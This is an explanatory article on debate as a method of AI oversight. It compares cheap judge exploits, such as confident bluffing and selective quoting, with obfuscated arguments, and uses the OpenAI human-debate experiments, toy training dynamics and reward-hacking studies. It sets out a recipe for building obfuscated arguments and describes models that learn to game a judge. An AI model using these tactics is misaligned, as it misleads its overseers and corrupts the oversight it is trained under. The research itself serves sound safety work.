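# Whether trained debaters exploit the judge cheaply before they learn obfuscated arguments

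## Debate training and two ways it can fail

Debate training is a proposed way to train AI models on tasks whose results people cannot easily check. Two models argue before a judge, the judge picks a winner, and reinforcement learning (training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score) adjusts the models so that they win more often. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way to get honest answers from systems with more knowledge than the people supervising them. Researchers also use "debate" to describe already trained models arguing with one another to give a user a better answer, but those debates don't change the models.

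Such a method is needed because developers commonly train chat models on people's ratings of their answers, which works only as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. Even an expert lawyer would need a very long time to confirm that such a contract does what the client wanted. But if a second model flags a possible mistake in a few lines, the lawyer can check those lines quickly.

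### The game and where the reward comes from

In the original version of the game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses. After training, a user can ask a question and take the opening answer without running the debate.

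Several recent experiments use an asymmetric form of debate in which a proposer offers and defends an answer, and a critic earns reward when the judge rejects it. Some papers call the two debaters Alice and Bob. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran this form at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model supplies the scores. The proposer writes a solution, the critic writes a critique, and the judge, itself a language model, reads both and votes on whether the proposer's final answer is correct. The researchers sampled the judge eight times per debate. The proposer's reward, r, was the fraction of votes in its favor, and the critic's was 1 − r, so six votes out of eight gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had an answer key,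 but in the debate runs they used it only to measure training progress, not to set rewards.

That setup also commonly uses a single model to play both roles under different instructions, so the critic is never much weaker than the proposer. The judge usually stays frozen, so it gets no better or worse at judging as the debaters train.

The judge is also deliberately weaker than the debaters, since debate would be of little use if the judge could already solve every problem. Debate is meant for cases where a person oversees a system more capable than they are, or where an older model oversees the training of its successor, which Kenton and colleagues think is a natural way for AI development to proceed. Their judge could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The debater started slightly below that and soon overtook it. Other researchers create the gap by hiding something from the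 judge, such as a passage of text that only the debaters can read. Shah and colleagues see drawbacks in both approaches. Hiding a text leaves the judge's reasoning ability intact, while a much weaker model may follow arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise.

### The hope that lies are easier to refute than to tell

Irving and colleagues rest the proposal on a single claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example. A proposer submits a large pull request, a set of changes to a computer program. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The critic disputes one step, a call to an outside library, and says the library does not behave that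 way. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the company's live system runs a different version. A human judge can then settle the matter by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

A proposer who lies in such a debate has to keep every branch of the story standing, and the critic needs only one branch that falls. Irving and colleagues made this precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Let H be a judge who can carry out only short computations and who answers yes or no. With one proposal x and one critique y, the proposer can win on question q exactly when

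∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when some proposal survives every possible critique. Each further round adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of rounds can grow in step with the size of the question (polynomially, in the technical sense), then perfect play settles every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who merely checks single answers reaches only the class NP, which most computer scientists believe to be much smaller.

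The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic finds any flaw that exists, and that the judge rules correctly on the small claim at the end. Either assumption can fail with real debaters and judges. Roughly, obfuscated arguments arise when the first fails, and exploitation of the judge arises when the second does.

The original proposal had another safeguard, which many experiments have since dropped. Irving and colleagues let both agents choose what to argue, even the same answer, so that neither would have to lie. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debaters are each assigned a statement, told not to concede, and told that winning is their primary objective. The proposer–critic game keeps the safeguard only in part. The proposer is free to pick the true answer, but a critic facing a correct answer can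 earn reward only by getting the judge to make a mistake.

### Cheap exploits and obfuscated arguments

Suppose the pull request contains a bug that will corrupt some customers' records. The judge must decide whether the code is safe to merge, and the proposer says it is.

A cheap exploit is a way to win by using style or framing to trigger an error by the judge. It needs no intricate argument and works on many questions. Here the proposer might write a long, confident reply, put the key sentences in bold, say that any experienced engineer will recognise the pattern, and quote only the half of a code comment that supports its case. Even if the critic has found the bug and named the line, the judge sides with the proposer. The same style would work on the next pull request, and probably on a geometry problem too. Critics can do this too, by declaring that sound code is broken in a tone the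 judge finds hard to resist.

An obfuscated argument supports a false conclusion and contains a few flaws that neither debater can locate. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after running debates between people. In the same case, the proposer might break "safe to merge" into two hundred smaller claims, each about one piece of the code and each plausible. Two of them are false, and the proposer does not know which. The critic has seen many programs and is rightly sure that something is wrong with this one, but cannot show what it is. If the critic challenges a claim at random, the claim holds up 99 times out of 100, and the judge is right to reject the objection.

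Barnes and Christiano point out that an honest case for a correct answer can look just like a long dishonest argument of this sort, so telling judges to distrust such arguments would count against honest debaters too. The honest case may also have hundreds of steps, with an opponent insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere. Every step that anyone checks in the honest case is right, but so is nearly every step in the dishonest one.

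In 2018, Irving and colleagues raised concerns similar to both failures. They asked whether people would simply believe what they already wanted to, and whether a debater could slip in a statement with a hidden flaw that the other never pointed out. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, separates the two most clearly. It sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that a debate-trained system is safe, and it lists "no obfuscated arguments" and "good human input" as different assumptions. To distinguish them, Buhl and colleagues imagine a procedure that would take far too much work to run, in which someone writes out every possible argument and counterargument and a judge rules on each line of dispute. This would expose an obfuscated argument by eventually reaching its false claims, but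 it wouldn't correct a judge who is swayed by emotion or a familiar prejudice, since the same judge would make the same mistake on every branch. Buhl and colleagues add that only systematic errors are a concern, because random errors should average out over many debates and a debater cannot learn to rely on them.

A more careful judge directly addresses easy exploits. It helps much less against obfuscated arguments, unless the judge becomes good enough to find flaws that the debaters themselves have missed, in which case it is no longer weaker than the debaters.

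### Two measures of accuracy

Researchers can evaluate debate training by proposer accuracy, which is how often the proposer's answers are correct, or by judge accuracy, which is how well the judge's verdicts match the truth. The two don't necessarily move together.

For judge accuracy, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Write TP for correct answers that the judge accepts, TN for wrong answers it rejects, FP for wrong answers it accepts and FN for correct answers it rejects. Then

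MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge who guesses scores about 0. This score is more useful than percent accuracy when most answers are correct or most are wrong. If 90% of the answers are wrong, a judge who rejects nearly every answer will be right about 90% of the time, even though its verdicts give the debaters almost no information.

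The table below uses invented numbers, for a hundred answers at each of three points, to show how the measures can come apart.

| | Correct answers | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Proposer's average reward | Judge's MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| After the critic learns to bluff | 70 | 30 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| After the proposer learns to bluff | 45 | 42 | 44 | 0.86 | 0.19 |

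When the critic bluffs, the judge rejects more than half of the correct answers and its MCC drops by almost half. Proposer accuracy still rises from 50% to 70%. That is possible because a correct answer wins 43% of the time and a wrong one only 10%, so the proposer still benefits from being right. The research group Arcadia Alignment, which studied debate in 2026 using a stand-in for training that takes little compute, also notes that the judge only has to be informative on average for the proposer to improve. When the proposer bluffs, a correct answer wins 93% of the time and a wrong one 80%. The proposer then gains little from solving the problem, and its accuracy and the judge's MCC both fall while the reward rises.

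Both of the lower rows show judge hacking, in which a debater gains reward from the judge's errors. Which measure matters more depends on what the developer wants to use. Arcadia Alignment prioritizes proposer accuracy, the accuracy of the policy that training produces. A developer who planned to rely on the verdicts or the critic's objections would have no reason to be reassured by the middle row. Neither measure distinguishes between kinds of failure, because a judge who accepts an obfuscated argument and a judge who is swayed by bold type each add one to the count of wrong answers accepted.

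### Why the order matters

The two main questions are which failure appears first in training, and whether, once someone has closed the easy exploits, further training pushes debaters towards honesty, another easy exploit, or obfuscation.

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever wins against the judge at hand, so a debater that can win with a confident bluff has no particular reason to build an argument of two hundred steps. Barnes and Christiano saw something similar in free-form debates between people, where it was less obvious what obfuscated arguments added because dishonest debaters could already use ambiguity, change the subject and deliberately misread their opponents. An experiment in which trained models do nothing worse than bluff is therefore weak evidence that they would not obfuscate, since they may never have needed to.

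It is equally weak evidence that debaters would turn to obfuscated arguments if bluffing stopped working, because the easiest way left to win might be to give the right answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) studied free-text debates in which the debaters could quote evidence and the judge could take part, and did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. It left open whether harder questions would change that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, looking at the earlier human debates in which obfuscation did emerge, call it "a likely attractor state in some settings". These positions are compatible, since a dishonest debater has far less room to mislead the judge when the debate is about a quotable text than when it depends on a long chain of reasoning.

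Which of them applies matters a good deal to a developer. If debaters become honest once the easy exploits are gone, then each patch (a change to the rules, the judge or the opponent that stops an exploit from working) is clear progress. If they turn to obfuscation instead, each patch replaces a failure that people can see with one that they mostly can't. Someone reading transcripts will notice capital letters and made-up quotations, but is unlikely to notice two false claims among two hundred. The tasks that debate training is meant for have no answer key, so a developer could not compute either kind of accuracy to find out which is happening.

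## How closing loopholes in human debates led to obfuscated arguments

In 2019 and 2020 a small team at OpenAI studied debate by having people play the debaters. One person honestly defended the right answer to a question, and another defended a wrong answer with whatever trick seemed likely to work. When the wrong answer won, the team tried to work out why, changed the rules and ran more debates. The team patched a series of exploits this way until it encountered obfuscated arguments, which it could not patch.

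### Physics puzzles and judges who know little physics

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first six months of the work. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The debaters understood these problems well and the judges did not, which stood in for the gap between a capable model and the person overseeing it. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. It set this high bar because debate relies on liars being at a systematic disadvantage, which a slight edge for honesty would not have shown.

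In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team had planned to use crowd workers as judges and worried that they would rush. But even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate and could question the debaters, the results were unreliable. Barnes explained why in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. If two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a listener who knows no physics can't tell which supposed mistake to look into, however carefully they listen.

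Barnes and Christiano report that the team later screened its judges, accepting people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. But the team put most of its effort into the debate rules.

### From evasion to recursion payments

At first, the dishonest debaters evaded questions. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater didn't want to answer, so they pretended not to understand ("What do you mean by the density varying?") and then asked a new question to take control of the discussion. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections still needed an answer. In many debates, both sides ended up repeating the best part of their own case.

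The fix was structured debate, in which the rules set the subject of each round so that debaters can't change it. Each debater supports an answer with two to four short claims, the other side objects, and the next round deals with a single disputed claim. The rounds continue on smaller and smaller claims, and whoever wins the last one wins the debate.

A dishonest debater could still mislead the judge by breaking the problem down in the wrong way and then making only true claims within that breakdown. The honest debater had to pick one claim to attack, and none of them was false. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round, called a meta-debate, about which answer was better given everything both sides had said in that round. The honest debater could choose that question for the next round and explain why the claims, taken together, didn't support the dishonest debater's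 answer.

Ambiguity was harder to deal with, and the structured format made it worse because 250 characters are too few to define a physical concept precisely. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, whose displacement does increase, or the ice and air together, whose displacement doesn't change. The water spills over only if the total displacement increases. The dishonest debater could claim that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone if the honest side denied that the displacement increased, or the ice and air together if the honest side denied that the water would spill over. Each reply was reasonable by itself, and a judge who saw only one of them couldn't notice the switch.

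Cross-examination was added to fix this. It lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent wrote the claim. The copy has no information about which step is now under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. The honest debater can ask it the same question several times. If it always answers "the ice alone", the honest debater attacks the step that this meaning makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. In theory, with debaters of unlimited computing power, cross-examination also expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, where even writing out a proof can take exponentially long.

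The team could not save a copy of a human debater, as developers can with a model, so it used backtracking as a substitute. If an answer surprised the opponent, the two debaters went back to where the term first came up and replayed the debate from there. This required some good faith from the debaters, even though they were otherwise trying their best to cheat.

Dishonest debaters could also exploit the rule for choosing which claim the next round takes up. If the choice passes at random between the debaters, a dishonest one can keep returning to the same question so that the debate never reaches a claim the judge can settle. Barnes and Christiano introduced recursion payments, which deduct a small part of a debater's score each time they choose. An honest debater who knows where the lie is loses a few points before reaching it and then recovers them, while a dishonest debater who attacks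 a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a flaw. Barnes told Filan that the team worried as much about a liar forcing a draw as about a liar winning, because nobody could use a method that mostly ended in draws.

The team also made smaller fixes. If one debater calls a claim 99.99% likely and the other correctly says 98%, the overconfident one will look better 98 times out of 100, so the team began to score debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities instead of on wins. Another rule helped honest debaters who knew that two claims couldn't both be true but not which one was false. They could now give the first claim 50%, and the second 0% assuming the first was true.

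### Why the patches stopped working

That last rule handled an obfuscated argument with only two claims, one of them flawed. The same approach fails with hundreds of claims, because the honest debater's doubt about any single claim becomes too small for a judge to act on.

The larger patches fail for a related reason, which is that they help an honest debater lead the judge to a lie only if the debater knows where it is. When neither debater knows, the honest one in a structured debate can only pick a branch at random. Cross-examination doesn't help, since the dishonest debater has no double meaning to protect and can answer every question consistently. Recursion payments even penalize the honest debater, who pays to search and finds nothing, just like a liar attacking a sound argument.

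Barnes and colleagues knew about obfuscated arguments before they had patched all the other problems. They described obfuscation, under the name "long computation problem", when cross-examination was new. At that point they had no recursion payments and simply let the dishonest debater choose where the debate went next. Obfuscated arguments were the problem that remained after they patched the others.

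Barnes and Christiano doubted the value of obfuscation in free-form debates, which fits the idea that it mattered most once the rules had removed easier tactics. Their doubts were strongest for debates with no structure and weaker for those where one side explained and the other asked questions. However, they based these doubts on a few examples, not win rates.

### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for constructing obfuscated arguments. The debater starts with a true or false answer to defend and looks for a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be important enough that accepting it when it is false gives the debater something useful. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies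 the answer, and defends both claims in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected plausible falsehoods that easily imply the wrong answer.

The opponent can only guess where the flaw is, because the sub-claim has a 50% chance of being true. If it were almost certainly true, the opponent would know that the mistake lay in the step from the sub-claim to the answer, and if it were almost certainly false, they would attack the sub-claim.

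Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. The debate is over whether it has any factors. The honest debater runs a test showing that it does, without finding them, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there is no factor below X and no factor above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which would be well on the way to factoring RSA-2048. Without that ability, the honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof of the test.

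The example depends on the debaters being unable to factor the number, because a debater who could would identify the false claim at once. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that 2,048-bit keys remained secure, and on 1 December the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) listed the public factoring record as 896 bits.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool anyone for long. The two cases look quite different, and the honest debater could tell the judge that mistakes in a short proof are much easier to find than factors of a huge number. The judge therefore has some reason to trust the proof if an opponent can't find a mistake in it, while failing to find a factor means very little. Barnes and Christiano worry more about physics, where they thought they could build obfuscated arguments for every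 question they had been studying, and where the honest and dishonest versions looked alike.

Their formal-logic example has no such giveaway. Let F be a false statement that the debater has to defend, and write A ⇒ F for "if A, then F", which is false only when A is true and F is false. The debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true and claims both A and A ⇒ F. Exactly one of these is false. To defend A, the debater picks another such statement, B, and claims B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To defend A ⇒ F, the debater does the same with a statement C. There are now four claims at the ends of the branches, or leaves, and one of them is false in every case:

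| Case | The false leaf |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | B ⇒ A |
| A false, B false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A true, C true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A true, C false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If A, B and C are independent coin tosses, each case has a probability of 25%. The step works at any depth, because a true claim produces two true claims, and a false one produces one true and one false. A false claim expanded to depth d therefore has 2^d leaves, exactly one of which is false. At depth 10 there are 1,024 leaves, so a random check finds the flaw about once in 1,000 tries, and a judge with time for ten checks finds it about 1% of the time. Even with 16 false leaves, a single check succeeds only 1.6% of the time.

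This undermines recursion payments, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a debater loses 2 points for choosing a branch and gains 100 for exposing a flaw. Over ten rounds, an honest debater who knows where the flaw is loses 20 points and gains 100. One who has to guess also loses 20 but can expect to gain only about 0.1. That debater does better to stop choosing branches, and the debate then ends with the false argument unrefuted.

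### What obfuscation needs in order to pay

An obfuscated argument has to be big, because a judge can check every leaf of an argument that has only four. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws together would make it fail. Their recursive format lets debaters build a large argument with little writing, though, because nobody writes out the whole tree. Over ten rounds at 250 characters, each debater writes at most 2,500 characters of argument, yet the case can rest on 1,024 leaves. A limit on the length of each statement does little to prevent obfuscation in a format like this.

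The sub-claims also have to sound normal, which is easier in some subjects than in others. Barnes told Filan that a roundabout argument in mechanics might look fishy to someone who knows that arguments from energy are usually simpler. In quantum physics, Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Even an expert who finds an argument suspicious has to explain why to the judge, and "this isn't how people normally solve these" is hard to prove in a debate.

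The opponent must also be unable to find the flaw. Shah and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the opponent can do no better than guess at random. Real opponents will often have some idea of where to look, but in a deep tree they may still be unlikely to find the flaw. An opponent who picks the right branch 70% of the time has about a 3% chance (0.7^10) of reaching the flaw in ten rounds. At 90% accuracy the chance is 35%, and a 50% chance requires about 93% accuracy. When the two debaters are copies of one model, the liar generally can't know where the flaw is either, because its opponent would know too.

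Finally, the judge must give no weight to doubts that the opponent can't pin down. The 2019 rules ensured this by treating an argument as correct if the other side could not point to a flaw. Buhl and colleagues note that a dishonest debater can use obfuscation to force a draw under such rules. An obvious remedy is to let the opponent say "I think there's a mistake, but I don't know where" and have the judge take it into account. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later built prover-estimator debate, a protocol based on stating such doubts as probabilities.

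Doing this naively would hurt honest debaters, who also need long arguments. Barnes and Christiano drew up one honest argument that already had about 30 claims with less than half of its branches filled in. The biggest disagreement over any of its final claims was between roughly 100% and 96%. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a claim about physics to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

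### Obfuscation by accident

A debater could follow every step of the recipe without intending to deceive, because it begins with an answer that "may or may not be true" and the debater could sincerely believe that answer.

The team found its first obfuscated argument partly by accident. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. Ignoring friction, they had to squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show higher pressure in one of the pipes, and so a longer jet. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. The dishonest side now had an argument that the honest side couldn't refute, though Barnes hadn't planned to hide anything in it. The perpetual motion argument might well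 have persuaded a judge anyway, but the team didn't want to rely on that, because judges would then have to weigh two large arguments, which debate is supposed to spare them from doing.

Something similar happened in mathematics, over a much longer time. According to the magazine Nautilus, Carlos Simpson published a paper in 1998 indicating that an earlier result by Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov might contain a mistake. Simpson had a counterexample but couldn't show where their proof went wrong, so it was unclear which side had made the error. Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in the meantime, went through the details for years and remained convinced that the proof was right until the autumn of 2013. Everyone involved was honest and expert, yet Simpson couldn't win the argument for 15 years, even though his objection was correct.

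A model in debate training could do the same thing by making a mistake deep in a long solution. If the critic suspects an error but can't find it, and the judge accepts the solution, the model gets the reward. Training then makes similar solutions more likely, whether or not the model knew this one was wrong.

### How hard the team looked, and what it left untested

The team deliberately looked for weaknesses in its debate rules. In August 2020 Barnes, in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, advertised for people who knew physics, were "very good at argumentation and deception" and believed that some dishonest strategy ought to win. They would face trained honest debaters before judges who had five minutes to decide the final round. If the volunteers found no hole in the rules, the team planned to recruit more people or offer prizes. This is a good way to find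 out whether an exploit exists, but it provides much less evidence about how soon a model guided only by its reward would find one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work. That fairly describes the Bernoulli debate, but not the argument trees that Barnes and Christiano published for questions about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Barnes and Christiano present those trees as examples of a deliberate tactic.

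No one tested the trees properly, either. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaws without reading every claim. When a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts, the answer was "Not systematically". Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", and that other people shouldn't necessarily believe the result on that basis. A physicist who had not helped write the trees might have found the mistakes quickly, or might have easily told the honest versions from the flawed ones. If so, obfuscation would be a much smaller problem, at least in elementary mechanics.

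Using people instead of models could bias the result in either direction. In reply to the same reader, the team noted that humans may not be naturally very good at this strategy and that models might be better, in which case the danger is greater than the experiments suggest. But these debaters had a theory of where debate was weak, and could try a strategy as soon as somebody described it to them. A model in training has to produce an obfuscated argument by chance, and win with it, before gradient descent, which adjusts the model step by step, can make such arguments more common.

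## Why training tends to find cheap exploits first

A winning strategy takes over sooner in debate training if the starting model already uses it often, if it wins much more than the alternatives, if it works on many questions, and if few parts have to be in place before it wins anything. Bluffing in a confident tone seems to meet all four conditions. Building an argument around a flaw that nobody can find seems to fail most of them, even if it would win more often in the end.

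### A toy model of competing strategies

Suppose a debater has a few fixed strategies and training shifts it towards the ones that win more. The replicator equation from evolutionary game theory describes this in the simplest way. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, built a training method for game-playing agents on it. Let pᵢ be the share of debates in which the debater uses strategy i, uᵢ that strategy's win rate, and ū the average win rate across all the debater's strategies. Then

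dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (uᵢ − ū).

For any two strategies i and j the average cancels out, which leaves

d/dt ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = uᵢ − uⱼ.

The log-odds between two strategies change at a rate equal to the difference in their payoffs. The time a rare strategy takes to overtake a common one is therefore the log of the ratio of their starting shares, divided by the rare strategy's lead in win rate.

Suppose honest play wins 55% of debates and makes up almost all of the debater's behavior at the start. An emphatic tone wins 75% but starts at 1% of behavior, and obfuscation wins 85% but starts at one in a million. With these invented numbers, tone overtakes honesty after ln(99)/0.20, or about 23 time units, and obfuscation overtakes tone after ln(10,000)/0.10, or about 92.

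| Time | Honest play | Emphatic tone | Obfuscation | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.55 |
| 23 | 50% | 50% | 0.05% | 0.65 |
| 46 | 1% | 98% | 1% | 0.75 |
| 92 | under 0.001% | 50% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 120 | under 0.001% | 6% | 94% | 0.84 |

Obfuscation has the fastest growth rate from the start, but it doesn't catch up with honesty until time 46, when nearly every debate is already won on tone. It overtakes tone at time 92. That time depends only logarithmically on obfuscation's starting share, so making obfuscation ten times as common at the start would reduce the time to 69. Halving obfuscation's lead over tone, from ten percentage points to five, would double the time to 184.

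Hennes and colleagues show that the ordinary softmax policy gradient, a standard way of training such agents, multiplies each strategy's update by the strategy's own share, so rare strategies grow even more slowly than under the replicator equation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the same extra factor for a mixture of policies. The paper gets the replicator equation only with a "natural" gradient, which measures a step by how much the behavior changes rather than how much the parameters do. The extra factor greatly slows the growth of very rare behavior. With two strategies at a time and the same invented numbers, tone needs about 270 time units to catch up with honesty under the ordinary gradient, and obfuscation needs about five million to catch up with tone.

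A language model doesn't store its strategies as separate entries in a list, so neither version should be taken as a forecast. The win rates would also change, because the opponent learns, a patch can stop the judge from rewarding tone, and honest play wins more often as the model gets better at the task.

### Behavior too rare to sample

The equations also treat a share of one in a million as a real quantity that can grow smoothly. An actual training run draws a finite number of rollouts (complete attempts by the model) and learns from those. A run with 512 rollouts a step for 100 steps draws 51,200 in all. The chance that a one-in-a-million behavior appears even once is

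1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^51,200 ≈ 5%.

In the other 95% of such runs, training gets no direct evidence that obfuscation wins. The emphatic tone, at 1%, would appear about five times in the first step. The run would need about 1,350 steps for an even chance of obfuscation appearing once, and a single winning example would still move the model only slightly.

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, scores each output against other outputs for the same question. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) notes that when a model is rewarded only for correct answers, the algorithm learns nothing from a group with no correct outputs. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) describes this kind of training as largely amplifying outputs that already succeed, and cites evidence that training often improves a model's success rate on one attempt but does little for its chance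 of succeeding at least once in many attempts.

This protection weakens as runs get bigger. A run a thousand times as large would draw about 51 examples of a one-in-a-million behavior. A strategy can also become more likely before it first appears, if training happens to strengthen a similar behavior.

### Best-of-n selection and KL penalties

Researchers often study optimization without training by using best-of-n selection. Arcadia Alignment did this for debate, with pools of 50 proposals per question. If a pool holds N answers and an answer has rank r, where rank N is the one the judge scores highest, best-of-n picks that answer with probability

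(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws outranks the answer, and the second is the chance that all of them rank below it. In a pool of 50 answers, best-of-10 raises the chance of selecting the top answer from 2% to 18%.

Best-of-n can raise a strategy's share of arguments from p to at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than n times p, even if the strategy always outscores every other. Best-of-10 could take the emphatic tone from 1% to nearly 10%. It could take obfuscation from one in a million to one in 100,000, and at that starting rate only about one in every 20,000 pools of 50 arguments would contain an obfuscated one. If obfuscation starts out that rare, its absence from a best-of-n experiment is almost no evidence about what long training would produce. Best-of-n can also understate cheap exploits because, as Arcadia Alignment points out, it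 treats each question separately, so it can't show a debater learning a trick on one question and using it on all the others.

Many training recipes also include a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model drifts from its starting behavior. KL divergence is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows, the best possible policy under such a penalty is

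π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where π₀(x) is the starting model's probability of output x, r(x) is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A behavior with zero probability at the start therefore keeps zero probability, whatever it would have won.

If we treat the invented win rates as rewards, this formula has the same form as the toy model, with 1/β in place of time. Tone overtakes honesty once β falls below about 0.044 (1/23), but obfuscation overtakes tone only below about 0.011 (1/92). Between those values, the best policy is mostly emphatic bluffing, and longer training wouldn't change that. A developer who weakened the penalty to get more learning could lead the debater to favor obfuscation, even with the same judge and rules.

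The two methods can be compared by how far they move a model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the KL divergence of a best-of-n policy from the starting model is at most ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for best-of-10. Raising the emphatic tone from 1% to half of all outputs requires a divergence of at least 1.6, while raising obfuscation from one in a million to half requires at least 6.2.

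### How long planted exploits take to spread

Experiments with planted exploits support part of this account. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI training company Prime Intellect asked a small language model to write stories about an ancient forest. Each experiment gave a hidden bonus for a different word.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
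|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits are slow to emerge but not safe. The results fall between the two versions of the toy model. "Midnight" was a fifth as common as "forgotten" and took 7 more steps, while "copper" was a fifth as common as "midnight" and took 27 more. Under the replicator equation the two delays would be equal, and under the ordinary gradient the wait would grow about fivefold each time. The lowest frequencies are rough, though, because all six frequencies are multiples of 1/640, so the three rarest words may have appeared only one, two and three times before training.

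A judge's biases are closer to what a debater would exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to a model judge's score for outputs with a chosen feature, then trained a small model against that judge on instruction-following and health questions. The features included certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular layout. In six of the eight runs, the model began exploiting the bias between steps 68 and 478. In the other two it never did, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the rewarded feature was too rare in answers to those kinds of question.

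They also found that a model exploited a feature sooner if it tended to occur in good answers. On the health questions, the use of blessing phrases rose sharply at step 68 and favored words at step 91. Self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, didn't rise sharply until step 460. The same effect probably helps debaters learn a confident tone. If the starting model sounds surer when it is right, then training strengthens the tone every time it rewards a correct solution, even before the model has bluffed successfully. Training could strengthen long chains of reasoning in the same way on hard problems, where correct solutions need them.

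How often a model hacks at the start of training doesn't by itself determine how soon hacking becomes common, though. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems with loopholes in the grading, and measured when at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach that point. The same starting model also gave very different results depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. With more attempts per problem, models reached that point sooner, as expected if finding a rare trick is the bottleneck.

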